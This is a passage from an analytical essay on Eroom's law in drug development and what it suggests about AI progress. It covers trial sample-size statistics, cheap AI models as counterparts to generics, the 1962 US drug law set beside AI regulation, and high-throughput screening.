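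So the older drugs removed most, but not all, of the market for the new class. Vonoprazan's sales are growing quickly, and Phathom believes they could reach $1 billion a year from specialists alone. Much of the cost of competing has come after approval. In that same quarter Phathom spent $55.3 million on selling and administration, about seven times the $7.8 million it spent on research. The Eroom ratio excludes selling costs because they are not R&D. If better-than-the-Beatles only made new drugs hard to sell, it could not explain Eroom's law.

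### Why small improvements are expensive to prove

Effective older drugs raise research costs when they shrink the improvement that a new drug's trial has to detect. Merck, an American drug company, tested cholesterol drugs both with and without this problem.

Merck's simvastatin was one of the first statins, drugs that reduce the liver's production of cholesterol. The Scandinavian Simvastatin Survival Study (1994) gave either simvastatin or a placebo to 4,444 people with heart disease and high cholesterol. Over about five years, 28.0% of the placebo group had a major coronary event, such as a heart attack, compared with 19.4% of the simvastatin group. About 12% of the placebo group died from any cause, compared with about 8% of the simvastatin group.

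Anacetrapib, which Merck developed two decades later, blocks a protein that moves cholesterol between particles in the blood. By then doctors could not ethically withhold statins from heart patients, so everyone in its main trial, REVEAL, took atorvastatin, and half took anacetrapib as well. The trial followed 30,449 people for about four years. Major coronary events occurred in 10.8% of the patients taking both drugs, compared with 11.8% of those taking only atorvastatin. The difference was statistically significant, but about 100 people had to take anacetrapib for four years to prevent one event. The drug also remained in body fat long after patients stopped taking it. In October 2017 Merck announced it would not apply for approval.

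The difference in trial size follows from the statistics. Patients vary for reasons unrelated to treatment, and this random variation in a group's average shrinks with the square root of the group's size. An effect half as large requires half as much noise and therefore four times as many patients. Statisticians often express the size of an effect as *d*, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, the usual spread between individuals. A trial that accepts a 5% risk of a false positive and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real effect needs about

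patients per group ≈ 16 ÷ d²

For an effect of 0.5 that gives 64 patients per group, and for an effect of 0.1 it gives 1,600. When the outcome is a yes or no, such as having a heart attack or not, the equivalent formula is

patients per group ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of the two groups that have the outcome. Applying it to the results of four trials shows how much the comparison matters:

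| Comparison | Result | Patients needed per group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simvastatin against placebo | 19.4% against 28.0% had a coronary event | 380 |
| Anacetrapib plus statin against statin | 10.8% against 11.8% had a coronary event | 15,700 |
| Vonoprazan against lansoprazole, erosive reflux disease | 92.9% against 84.6% healed | 220 |
| Vonoprazan against placebo, eosinophilic esophagitis | 37.5% against 6.8% responded | 25 |

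Merck needed about 40 times as many patients to show anacetrapib's effect as to show simvastatin's. The simvastatin trial was larger than its row in the table suggests because it was designed mainly to detect a reduction in deaths, which are rarer than heart attacks. The two trials also defined coronary events slightly differently, but neither point accounts for a 40-fold gap.

*Vonoprazan Meets Primary Endpoint in Phase 2 Eosinophilic Esophagitis Trial* (Brooks, 2026) reports the Phase II trial in the last row. In eosinophilic esophagitis, immune cells gather in the gullet and make swallowing difficult. No acid suppressor has FDA approval for the disease, so Phathom could compare vonoprazan with a placebo, and 95 adults were enough for a clear result after 12 weeks. A Phase III trial will have to be larger, if only to detect side effects. Vonoprazan may also be harder to sell than to prove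 effective, because doctors already often prescribe proton pump inhibitors off-label for this disease. Phathom's trial did not compare vonoprazan with them.

Anacetrapib needed a much larger trial than simvastatin partly because statins had already lowered patients' coronary risk to 11.8%. If it had still cut coronary events by about 31%, as simvastatin did, a trial would have needed about 1,070 patients per group, compared with 380 for simvastatin. The lower starting risk therefore explains roughly a threefold increase, and anacetrapib's smaller proportional effect explains the remaining 15-fold increase.

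Statins account for part of that smaller effect too. Anacetrapib cut harmful cholesterol by about 18%, but this was a small absolute reduction because atorvastatin had already brought levels so low. At the cholesterol levels of the 1994 trial, the same percentage would have been a reduction more than twice as large. Anacetrapib's mechanism was also less effective than that of simvastatin, which cut harmful cholesterol by about a third, and this weakness looks more like a result of the low-hanging fruit having already been picked.

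### Scarce ideas or scarce rewards

Imagining a world without generics helps separate the low-hanging-fruit problem from the better-than-the-Beatles problem. If easy discoveries have run out, new drugs would be no easier to find in that world, but if competition from old drugs is the obstacle, many abandoned drugs would immediately become worth developing. Soraprazan fits the competition account, because chemists found it and several other drugs that block the acid pump in the same way, but had no disease that these drugs treated much better than omeprazole.

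Besides the risk of circularity, Scannell gives several reasons for ranking the low-hanging-fruit theory lower. The number of compounds that chemists could make is effectively infinite. Biologists know of many proteins and disease mechanisms that no drug yet exploits. Even for advanced Alzheimer's disease and hard-to-treat cancers, researchers can easily propose treatments but struggle to tell which will work before testing them in people.

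These reasons show that there are plenty of untested ideas, but not that there are plenty of good ones. A library of a billion compounds could contain very few useful drugs. Scannell also concedes that the two problems are linked. Once a disease has good generics, companies move to diseases that researchers have not yet learned to treat, and some of these may be impossible to treat with drugs. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the industry left the easy diseases because they were no longer profitable or because it ran out of easy discoveries.

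Some of the best evidence that discoveries get harder comes from outside medicine. Bloom and colleagues found an 18-fold rise in chip researchers, which means that research productivity in chips fell by about 7% a year. Yields of major US crops grew by a steady 1.5% a year between 1969 and 2009, but research effort rose 6- to 24-fold, depending on the crop. For new drugs, research productivity in 2014 was about a fifth of its 1970 level. Clancy's *Innovation gets (mostly) harder* reviews this work alongside complementary studies and reaches the conclusion in its title.

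The chip result is particularly useful because competition from cheap predecessors explains little of it. Buyers abandon old chips within a few years, and engineers build each generation on the methods of the last. But the result depends on measuring growth in percentages. Intel's first microprocessor, released in 1971, had 2,300 transistors, so a 35% increase would add about 800. In 2014, the same percentage added hundreds of millions.

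An essay in the magazine Asterisk argues that ideas may be getting harder to sell rather than harder to find. If seed companies bred better crops but farmers didn't plant them, yields would stagnate, and the method of Bloom and colleagues would count this as a failure of research. The essay relies on a 2025 working paper by Teresa Fort and colleagues, who counted patents instead. Patents per dollar of R&D at the average US firm rose by 50% after 1977, although the data are noisy enough that there may have been no change. Breakthrough patents, defined as those whose wording differs from that of earlier patents but resembles that of later ones, roughly tripled per dollar.

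Over the same period, the stock market value of the average patent fell. Asterisk attributes this to weaker competition, saying that productive firms take market share from unproductive ones less readily than they used to. Soraprazan fits the claim that discovery can continue while its rewards shrink, but weaker competition doesn't explain its case. Omeprazole kept its customers because it was good and cheap, which is how a market should work.

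Patents are also a poor guide to progress in drug research. A company patents a molecule years before it knows whether the molecule helps patients, and most candidates then fail in trials. Patents per dollar could therefore rise while working drugs per dollar fell. The patent evidence weakens the general claim that ideas are running out, but it doesn't show that effective drugs are as easy to find as before. Scannell is probably right that in well-treated diseases, competition from generics did more damage than the loss of easy discoveries, but that loss is hard to dismiss in the remaining diseases.

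### Cheap models in the place of generics

Older and smaller AI models resemble generics: they remain useful while newer products compete with them, and the price of a fixed level of capability falls quickly. Artificial Analysis' *Meta* lists one developer's models, with each model's combined score on nine benchmarks and its average cost per task. The labels in brackets are settings for how much the model reasons before it answers.

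| Model | Score | Cost per task | Minutes per task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Muse Ember (max) | 36 | $0.14 | 4.2 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (max) | 37 | $2.39 | 15.1 |
| Muse Wonder (high) | 41 | $4.56 | 12.9 |
| Muse Wonder (max) | 44 | $6.95 | 18.0 |

Users paid about 50 times as much per task for eight more points. Meta had released Ember by early November 2026, about two months after Spark 1.3 appeared. Ember came within a point of Spark 1.3 at a seventeenth of the cost. These prices exclude what Meta spent to develop the models.

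The extra points are worth paying for only if the task is valuable enough. Eight points on such an index correspond only roughly to eight more successes per hundred tasks, but on that assumption Muse Wonder would cost an extra $681 per hundred tasks, or about $85 per additional success. That would be worth it to a law firm checking a contract but not to a shop answering routine customer emails.

A buyer who can easily check the results can also try the cheap option first, as health systems do with generics. On the same rough reading of the scores, Ember would attempt a hundred tasks for $14 and complete 36. Sending the other 64 to Muse Wonder would cost $445, for a total of $459, compared with $695 for sending all hundred to Muse Wonder. Meta's revenue from this customer's use of Muse Wonder, its expensive model, would fall by over a third, even if no other model could do the remaining work.

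Meta sells Ember itself and can decide how far to let it undercut Muse Wonder. Open-weight models are closer to generics, because rival sellers of the same model compete on price. *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* (Willison, August 2026) reported that this small model had tied with GPT-5.6 Luna, which OpenAI had released about a month earlier. Qwen also scored one point below two models with 28 and 63 times as many parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Willison has run Qwen on a laptop.

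Drug companies typically sell a new drug for more than a decade before generics arrive. A product that costs $1 billion to develop must earn about $7 million a month to recover that money if a cheap rival appears after 12 years, and $167 million a month if one appears after six months. The leading AI models are almost as exposed to cheaper rivals as Luna was. In July 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) found two models within three points of the leader, Claude Fable 5, at roughly a third of its cost per task.

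An open-weight model with the same score is not a true generic. The FDA requires a generic to contain the same active ingredient as the original drug and deliver it to the body in the same way, so doctors can substitute it freely. Two AI models with the same score can fail on different tasks. They can also differ in price. In September, models tied at 61 on an earlier version of the index cost from $0.55 to $1.23 per task (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Some buyers apparently pay for things the score does not measure, such as reliability, or are slow to switch. Either would give the developer of a new model more protection from open-weight competitors than a drug company has from generics.

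### Telling 81% from 80%

The arithmetic of drug trials applies unchanged to AI benchmarks. If one model solves 70% of a large class of problems and another solves 80%, a tester needs about 300 test items per model to be fairly sure of detecting the difference. If they solve 80% and 81%, the tester needs about 25,000. The software-repair benchmark SWE-bench Verified has 500 items, so two models with success rates around 80% would have to differ by about seven percentage points for it to distinguish them reliably.

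These figures assume that each model gets its own random set of items. Testers usually give all models the same items, which removes the noise from one model drawing an easier set. Only the items where the models disagree then help show which is better. If only the better model is right on 5.5% of items and only the weaker one on 4.5%, the test needs about 7,800 items instead of 25,000. Drug trials can rarely test both drugs on the same patients, because a patient who has had a heart attack on one drug cannot go back and try the other.

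Running so many tests is cheap by the standards of medicine. At Muse Wonder's $6.95 per task, 25,000 tasks would cost about $174,000, and a developer could run them in parallel and finish within days, whereas REVEAL took years and involved 30,000 people. Writing the tasks is harder. At one hour of expert time each, 25,000 would take more than 12 person-years, and experts would have to replace the tasks once developers had trained on them.

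AI testers can also make their tests harder. When Artificial Analysis (2026) revised its index in June, it replaced some benchmarks with more difficult ones that better separate the leading models. Two models that score 80% and 81% on easy tasks might score 30% and 45% on hard ones, and about 160 items per model would be enough to detect that larger difference. Doctors can't make a disease harder to treat, so Merck didn't have this option when it tested anacetrapib against heart disease. Choosing patients at higher risk helps a little, but statins have lowered their risk too.

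Although a harder test shows that a model is better at hard tasks, a customer with easy tasks may not notice a difference. If the model's success rate rose by one percentage point, someone who gives it 20 tasks a week would see, on average, one extra success every five weeks, and one unlucky week could easily hide it. The customer would have little reason to pay more, even if the developer had proved the improvement.

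### Lower rewards and the cost of the next gain

Cheap predecessors clearly threaten the income of AI developers, but it is less clear that they raise the cost of the next gain, which is the quantity that corresponds to Eroom's law. AI companies spend little to prove that a new model is an improvement. They can also use older models to help build newer ones, which drug companies can't do with generics. If open-weight models also spread useful methods, a good predecessor may make the next model cheaper to develop.

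For many tasks, there is also no earlier AI model that does the work adequately. Muse Wonder scored 44 on an index made up mostly of demanding professional, scientific and programming work, so buyers of that work are closer to patients with an untreated disease than to heart patients on statins. Their alternative to a better model is to pay a person or leave the job undone. A general-purpose model can also earn money from thousands of such tasks at once, whereas Merck had to recover the cost of anacetrapib from heart patients alone.

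The history of drugs suggests how the cost of AI progress could still rise. As cheap models take over ordinary work, developers will earn most from tasks that current models do badly, much as drug companies turned to Alzheimer's disease after good generics had filled the easier markets. Models may do some of these tasks badly only because nobody has tried hard enough to improve them. Other tasks may be inherently difficult, for instance because nobody can quickly check whether an answer is right, which makes it hard to train a model on them. Each gain on those tasks would cost more. The low-hanging-fruit problem would be the direct cause, and cheap predecessors would only determine when developers ran into it.

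If only the rewards fell, developers would probably drop their least promising projects first, so progress would slow while the average cost of each gain could fall.

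## The 1962 US drug law and the rising demands of regulators

Regulators' demands raise research costs for every drug, whereas cheap predecessors raise them only in some diseases. Before selling a drug, a company must pay for the evidence the FDA requires, and that money counts as R&D in the Eroom ratio. Scannell and his co-authors called the growth of these demands the cautious-regulator problem. In their account, each drug disaster leads regulators to ask for more evidence, and they rarely drop a requirement afterwards, even where they could do so with little risk to patients.

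The 1962 US drug law was the biggest single tightening of drug regulation. It probably about doubled the cost of a new drug, which is a large effect for one law but a small part of the 80- to 100-fold rise. Regulators demand much less of AI developers, and most of their requirements apply too late in development to raise the cost of the next advance.

### Thalidomide and the Kefauver-Harris Amendment

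Under a 1938 law, an American drug company had to send the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe. If the agency did not object within 60 days, the company could start selling it. The company did not have to show that the drug worked, and before approval it could give the drug to doctors for "investigational" use with practically no supervision.

One of the first applications Frances Kelsey reviewed as a new FDA medical officer was for thalidomide, a sedative that doctors abroad widely prescribed for morning sickness. Canada and 20 European and African countries had already approved it, according to Clarke's *50 Years*, an FDA article on the 1962 law's anniversary. Kelsey found the safety data incomplete and refused to approve the drug despite growing pressure from the company. In 1961, reports began to link thalidomide to babies born with shortened or missing limbs. The Embryo Project Encyclopedia's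 *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* attributes more than 10,000 birth defects worldwide to the drug.

The drug also harmed some Americans. Seidman's *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, a 1977 essay on the dispute over the law, reports that 1,200 US doctors had received more than 2.5 million "experimental" tablets. About 20,000 patients took the drug, including 624 women whom doctors reported as pregnant, and the doctors had no legal duty to tell them it was experimental. The FDA counts 17 affected births in the country. Seidman counts ten, but includes only women who got the drug from American sources and took it in the first three months of pregnancy.

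Senator Estes Kefauver had been calling for stricter drug regulation for two years, with little support. Once The Washington Post had told Kelsey's story, both houses of Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendment unanimously, and President Kennedy signed it on 10 October 1962. The law and the regulations under it changed four things:

- Companies had to prove that a drug worked, through "adequate and well-controlled" studies by qualified experts.
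- A drug could go on sale only after the FDA had actively approved it. The agency had 180 days to decide, and its silence no longer counted as consent.
- Before testing a drug in people, a company had to show the FDA its animal results and trial plans, and the participants had to give informed consent.
- After approval, companies had to report side effects promptly.

The 1962 law only partly addressed the thalidomide disaster. Thalidomide worked as a sedative, so requiring proof of effectiveness would not have stopped it, and Kelsey had already blocked it under the old law. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, quotes two drug researchers who argue that even the 1962 rules would not have kept it out, because laboratories did not commonly use the strain of rodent that would have revealed the harm. The law's controls on human testing, however, did address what had gone wrong in the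 United States, where thousands of people took an unapproved drug without knowing it.

### Measuring what the law cost

Far fewer new drugs reached American patients after 1962. In *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (1978), the economists Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas counted 233 introductions from 1957 to 1961, 93 from 1962 to 1966 and 76 from 1967 to 1971.

In 1973, the economist Sam Peltzman published the best-known estimate of how much of this the law had caused. He fitted an equation to the years 1948 to 1962 that predicted the number of new drugs from the demand for medicine, using measures such as prescriptions and spending on doctors. He then used the equation to forecast what would have happened without the law. According to *Peltzman Revisited* (Mulligan, 2021), the forecast was 41 new drugs a year and the actual number was 16, about 60% fewer.

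Peltzman also estimated the loss in dollars. Patients saved roughly $100 million a year by buying fewer useless drugs, but lost $300 million to $400 million because they had fewer new drugs and less information about them. They lost another $50 million because weaker competition kept prices up. The net effect was like a 5 to 10% tax on prescriptions.

This method is weak because it attributes to the law the effects of everything that changed after 1962 except demand. Thalidomide frightened doctors and drug companies as well as Congress. The economist Stanley Lebergott argued that companies would have tested fewer adventurous drugs even "if the entire FDA staff had gone fishing for the next couple of years".

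Peltzman also got a hostile reception in the Senate in 1973. FDA officials testified that the decline had begun before 1962 and that the number of truly important drugs had held steady for 22 years. Peltzman replied that an unpublished version of the agency's list showed a significant drop. The market data support him on this point. New drugs' share of prescription drug sales fell from 20.0% to 5.5% over the three periods, at least as steeply as the number of new drugs, so the missing drugs were not all trivial. But senators objected to any measure of a drug's worth that relied on sales, arguing that doctors often prescribed badly.

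The number of drugs before the law is also uncertain. The trade list behind the 1978 counts gives about 47 a year, whereas the FDA's later records give only 19. Peltzman's figure of 16 a year after the law would be a small decline from 19. But the later records may leave out drugs that have since disappeared, so the real fall was probably larger than this and smaller than the trade list suggests.

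Grabowski and colleagues tried to separate the law from everything else by using Britain as a control. British companies had access to the same science, and British doctors had even more reason to fear another thalidomide, because the drug had been on sale there. But Britain did not require formal proof that a drug worked until 1971. The study divided the number of new drugs that each country's industry discovered and introduced at home by its R&D spending about five years earlier:

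| Period | US: new drugs per $1 million of R&D (1963 dollars) | UK: same measure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1960–61 | 0.232 | 0.408 |
| 1962–66 | 0.054 | 0.232 |
| 1966–70 | 0.039 | 0.144 |
| 1970–74 | 0.029 | 0.061 |

By 1966–70 research productivity had fallen about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. If American productivity would have fallen as much as Britain's without the law, the law accounts for the remaining factor of about two. A regression based on the assumption that American productivity would otherwise have declined at the British rate of 15% a year gave a factor of 2.3. Another version used the FDA's average approval time instead of a simple before-and-after comparison and gave 1.86. The average approval time rose from 7 months in 1962 to 27 months after 1967. Across all versions, the law raised the cost of a new drug by a factor of 1.8 to 2.3 in its first decade,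 which was more than a third of the total increase in that period.

Britain was an imperfect control because it introduced its own safety reviews in 1963 and because British companies that wanted to sell in America had to meet American rules. Both probably lowered British productivity, so the comparison understates the effect of regulation.

The last row of the table is harder to interpret. By 1970–74 the total fall since 1960–61 was eightfold in the United States and almost sevenfold in Britain, so the gap had nearly closed. Grabowski and colleagues suggest that Britain's stricter law of 1971 was responsible. That is plausible, but a shortage of good research opportunities that affected American companies a few years before British ones would also explain the numbers. The British baseline also covers only two years.

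### How much one law can explain

A 1.8- to 2.3-fold increase is about one doubling of cost, and Eroom's law describes more than six doublings. Without the 1962 law, a new drug would still have become 35 to 56 times as expensive by 2010.

A single law also causes a one-time drop in productivity, whereas Eroom's law describes a continuing decline. In the 1978 study's main equation, American research productivity was already falling by about 10% a year between 1954 and 1960. When the economists estimated the later trend from the data instead of assuming the British one, productivity fell by about 9% a year after 1960. The law seems to have lowered productivity once without making the yearly decline much steeper.

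Regulators' demands can explain the slope only if they kept growing, as the ratchet theory claims. Scannell and his co-authors gave two examples, the Ames test and long-acting insulin. The Ames test exposes bacteria to a drug to see whether it causes mutations. They suspected that it adds little to safety, although it still eliminates some candidates. Insulin glargine, which the FDA approved in 2000, had three pivotal trials (the large trials on which an approval rests), while its later rival insulin degludec had twelve. Regulators may not have caused all of this fourfold increase in about a decade, because a company entering a market that already has a good insulin also needs trials that persuade doctors and insurers.

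Older records show the same growth and the same difficulty in explaining it. Seidman lists the length of the applications that one company, Parke-Davis, sent to the FDA:

| Year | Product | Pages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1938 | An epinephrine preparation | 27 |
| 1948 | An expectorant | 73 |
| 1958 | Another new drug | 430 |
| 1962 | Norlestrin, a contraceptive | 12,370 |
| 1968 | Ketamine, an anaesthetic | About 72,000 |

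The products differ too much for a precise comparison, but the file grew nearly sixfold between 1948 and 1958 with no major change in the law. Most of the 12,370 pages in the 1962 file were probably complete before Kennedy signed the amendment that October. Some of this growth came from better science. An executive at the drug company Eli Lilly argued that tests for poisoning and birth defects had become more sophisticated, and that companies would have used them anyway to protect their reputations and avoid lawsuits.

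Officials are still likely to lean towards caution, because people injured by a bad drug can testify before Congress, while those who would have benefited from a missing drug usually do not know it. Alexander Schmidt, who ran the FDA in the mid-1970s, said that Congress had held more hearings on approved drugs than the agency could count, but that the agency could not find one about a failure to approve a drug.

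### When the rules loosened

Regulators have sometimes made approval easier. Between 1968 and 1972 the FDA approved no new heart drugs, partly because one official with the power to block them thought there were enough already. The agency began to remove such bottlenecks in 1970. In 1974 William Wardell, a pharmacologist who had documented useful drugs available in Britain but not in the United States, told the Senate that the FDA had "improved markedly".

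HIV led to faster approvals. In 1987 the FDA approved AZT, the first drug against the virus, about two years after laboratory tests had shown that it might work. The main trial had 282 patients and stopped early because 19 people had died on the placebo and one on AZT. In 1996 the agency approved another HIV drug, indinavir, in 42 days. Regulators accept more uncertainty when a disease is deadly and patients have no alternative. They are stricter with a new insulin, for example, because the existing ones are good. Part of the cautious-regulator problem therefore follows from the better-than-the-Beatles problem.

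A 1992 law loosened the system more generally by letting the FDA charge companies fees to pay for more reviewers, in return for meeting deadlines. Mulligan cites studies that found shorter approval times and large benefits for patients and companies, with minimal loss of safety. A similar law for generics in 2012 did not work as well, and their median approval time rose from 32 months to 42 by 2015. Mulligan suggests that the 1992 law succeeded because companies, patients and the FDA all gained, whereas faster approval of generics takes money from the owners of expired patents.

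Neither HIV nor the user fees changed the long-run decline in new drugs per dollar of research spending. The fees shortened the wait for a decision, but companies still had to run the same trials, which account for most of the spending.

### What the caution bought

The FDA's critics tend to count the drugs that patients went without, but patients were better off without some of them. When senators demanded that Peltzman name a drug that Americans were missing, the two examples given were practolol and oxprenolol, heart drugs on sale in Britain. British doctors later linked practolol to severe eye damage and to scarring of the abdominal lining that killed some patients, and its maker withdrew it in the mid-1970s.

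The new standard also applied to old drugs. According to the Neal Museum, government contractors spent the 1960s checking whether drugs approved between 1938 and 1962 worked. The FDA reports that companies had to withdraw or relabel thousands of products. Peltzman found that less than 10% of new drugs were ineffective, both before and after 1962. The two findings may be compatible, because Peltzman looked only at drugs with new active ingredients, while pharmacies then also sold many combinations and variants.

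In a 2026 interview, Lubroth's *A Conversation with Jack Scannell*, Scannell stands by the four causes but says he would rename the one about regulators, because the regulator probably reflects wider social expectations. He says few people would want to return to 1950, when doctors treated patients as "experimental material". If he is right, repealing the 1962 law would not bring back the costs of the 1950s, because patients would still sue, hospitals would still ask for evidence, and volunteers would still expect to know what they were taking.

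### Demands on AI developers in late 2026

The main American demands on AI developers are voluntary. In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with the White House on "Super Intelligence", the administration's term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

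In December they agreed on the dates reported in Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By 31 December each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to have an independent board committee review compliance. According to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the controls are meant to monitor models' alignment and "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways".

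The auditors have no deadline. The Accord also differs from drug approval in that a drug company has to convince the government, while each AI company hires its own auditor and answers to its own board.

So far, American AI policy has loosened as well as tightened. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which told developers of the largest models to share safety test results with the government, is now defunct, according to AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order that revived the idea of government access to powerful models before release. A draft had allowed 90 days for the review, but the final version allowed 30 after the industry objected, according to PPC Land. When the White House presented the Accord, the vice president praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them, as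 Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

The European Union's AI Act is binding, and since August 2025 it has required developers of general-purpose models to document them, publish a summary of their training data and adopt a copyright policy. Developers of the most powerful models must also test for severe risks and reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act presumes that any model whose training took more than 10^25 calculations belongs in this group. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission could begin to fine companies in August 2026, but models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

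Even a short review before release could be expensive for an AI company, because models lose their advantage quickly. If a $1 billion model has six months before a cheap rival appears, a 30-day review raises the monthly income needed to recover its cost from $167 million to $200 million, and a 90-day review raises it to $333 million. For a drug with 12 years before generics arrive, a 30-day delay raises the required monthly income by less than 1%. The AI figures assume the rival faces no delay. If every developer has to wait equally long, much of the loss disappears.

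### Why rules at release leave research costs alone

A delay of this kind reduces a model's revenue but barely changes the cost of developing the next one, because AI and drug research differ in a basic way.

A drug company cannot know whether a molecule helps patients without testing it in people, and since 1962 the FDA has controlled those tests from the first volunteer onwards. The regulated trials are therefore part of the research, because the company needs them to learn which of its ideas was right.

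An AI developer can run a new model on benchmarks as soon as training ends, and its engineers can use the model to write code and run experiments for the next one months before any customer sees it. The developer can also release a model to only some customers. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic had limited its Mythos model to selected partners, such as large technology companies and banks, and was adding 150 organisations to the group. If a regulator had refused general release, Anthropic would still have known what the model could do and been able to use it in research.

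European law largely preserves this difference. The duties on general-purpose models apply once a company places a model on the EU market. The Act's preamble excludes models that a company uses only for internal processes, unless those processes are essential to a product or service for others or affect people's rights. A developer must still notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the computing threshold, which can happen before training ends, but notification costs almost nothing.

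Release still matters to research because sales help pay for the next model and customers find faults and uses that benchmarks miss. Some AI products are also more like drugs than others. A system that recommends treatments, for example, may need clinical trials to show whether patients do better.

### Rules that would reach the research itself

Anthropic's own restraint comes closer to limiting research. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

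In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the training delay and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, or about one day for every 17 days of delay. The small effect is unsurprising, since Anthropic's smaller experiments continue and its competitors have not stopped. The estimate covers time but not cost, and a company that keeps paying for staff and computing during a pause gets less progress for its money.

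A government could impose something similar on every developer through a licensing system. Companies would need permission before any training run above a certain size, and would have to support their application with evidence from smaller models, much as the 1962 rule requires a drug company to submit its animal results before it tests a drug in people. Gathering evidence, waiting for decisions and having applications refused would all raise the cost of the next gain.

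Licensing by size would also tend to become stricter over time. The computing needed for a given level of performance has been falling about 2.8-fold a year, so after two years a developer could reach the licensed level with about an eighth of the computing and fall well below the threshold. To keep control of the same capability, regulators would have to lower the threshold every year and license more companies. If they cared only about the most powerful models, they could leave the threshold unchanged or even raise it.

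Limits on internal use would affect research even more directly, because companies use each model to help build the next. A two-week wait is minor for a company that produces a new model every six months, since it can use the previous model in the meantime. The FDA's average approval time in the late 1960s was 27 months. If researchers had to wait that long for each model, and the length of tasks that models can complete kept doubling every seven months, they would be working with models that handle tasks about a fourteenth as long as the newest ones can. In practice the gap would be smaller, because the wait would also slow progress.

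The cost of testing would also depend on what developers had to prove. If the rule set a maximum rate for a specific failure, testing could be cheap. About 30,000 tests without a failure are enough to show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, provided the model behaves in tests as it does in use. If developers had to prove that a model is safe in general, there would be no clear point at which testing was finished, and regulators could add requirements after every accident.

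Neither the Accord nor the EU's rules for general-purpose models require permission to train a model or to use it internally. That could change quickly after a disaster. Kefauver had made little headway for two years before the thalidomide disaster, after which Congress passed the 1962 law with no votes against it.

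## High-throughput screening and the limits of faster search

About nine in ten drugs fail in human trials. If two in ten succeeded instead of one, the cost of trials per approved drug would fall by about half, a saving similar in size to the cost the 1962 law added. Choosing better candidates is therefore very valuable, and from about 1990 companies tried to choose better by testing far more molecules in the laboratory before picking one.

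The success rate in human trials did not rise. Scannell and his co-authors blamed the brute-force bias, meaning companies' excessive faith in molecular biology and mass screening. The statistics of selection show how a company can screen a thousand times as many compounds and still choose no better ones. The same statistics apply to AI wherever developers use a cheap test to predict an outcome that is expensive to measure.

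### From live animals to robots

Before about 1990, a team of chemists tested perhaps 1,000 compounds in five years, often in live animals or living tissue, and redesigned the molecule after each result. The pharmacologist James Black worked this way on beta blockers for heart disease, testing compounds on a piece of beating guinea pig heart. His team went on to find the H2 blockers for ulcers. Brian Warrington, who later co-wrote the Eroom's law paper, was one of its chemists in the early 1970s. In the interview with Lubroth, Scannell recalls that the team did some of this work in whole animals, where they could measure stomach acid, the drug's passage through the body and its side effects all at once. Each round was slow and expensive and covered very few compounds, but it exposed most of a molecule's faults together.

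These researchers usually did not know which protein their drug acted on. They inferred that a receptor existed from how different tissues responded to different compounds. By the 1990s biologists could identify and produce single proteins, and companies began their searches with one of them, the drug's "target". In high-throughput screening, robots mix the target with each compound in a library of about a million and record which ones act on it. Chemists then improve the best hits and leave most questions about the whole body until later.

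In early versions of this method, chemists first made a compound as potent as possible against its target, and by the time they tested it in animals, its other properties were often too poor to fix. The method also cannot find a drug like metformin, a diabetes treatment whose mechanism scientists still dispute. Screening against one protein is also a poor way to find drugs that act on several proteins at once, as many psychiatric drugs do.

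According to the 2012 paper, the share of small-molecule drugs that succeed in human trials stayed about constant for 50 years. *When Quality Beats Quantity* instead reports that drugs fail more often now than in the 1970s. Neither finding proves that screening was useless. New drugs now face better competitors and stricter regulators, so screening may have improved the candidates just enough to offset these changes.

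Another way to judge the methods is by the successful drugs each produced. Swinney and Anthony (2011), in *How were new medicines discovered?*, traced the origins of drugs approved between 1999 and 2008. Of the 50 small molecules that worked in a new way, researchers had found 28 by watching what compounds did to cells or animals and only 17 by starting from a target. Eder, Sedrani and Wiesmann (2014), in *The discovery of first-in-class drugs*, extended the period to 2013 and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They credited 45 small molecules to target-based work and only eight to screening without a target, because they separately counted drugs developed from compounds with known effects.

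So the answer depends on definitions and dates, since work on a drug approved in 1999 may have begun before screening was automated. Both studies also count successes without accounting for spending, which matters because seventeen drugs would be an excellent result from a tenth of the industry's budget but a poor one from nine tenths.

### The value of a better test

Scannell and Bosley built a mathematical model to compare the value of more screening with that of better tests. Each candidate has two scores. The decision variable, *Y*, is its result on the test that the company uses to choose candidates. The reference variable, *R*, is the outcome that matters, such as how well the drug works in patients. Both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Their correlation, *ρ*, represents the test's predictive validity, or how closely its ranking of candidates matches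 the ranking by the real outcome. Validity differs from reliability, since a test on mice can produce consistent results that still predict human outcomes poorly.

The company advances every candidate whose test score reaches a threshold *y*ₜ. A candidate is good if its real outcome reaches another threshold, *r*ₜ. The success rate among the candidates that advance is then

success rate = P(*Y* ≥ *y*ₜ and *R* ≥ *r*ₜ) ÷ P(*Y* ≥ *y*ₜ)

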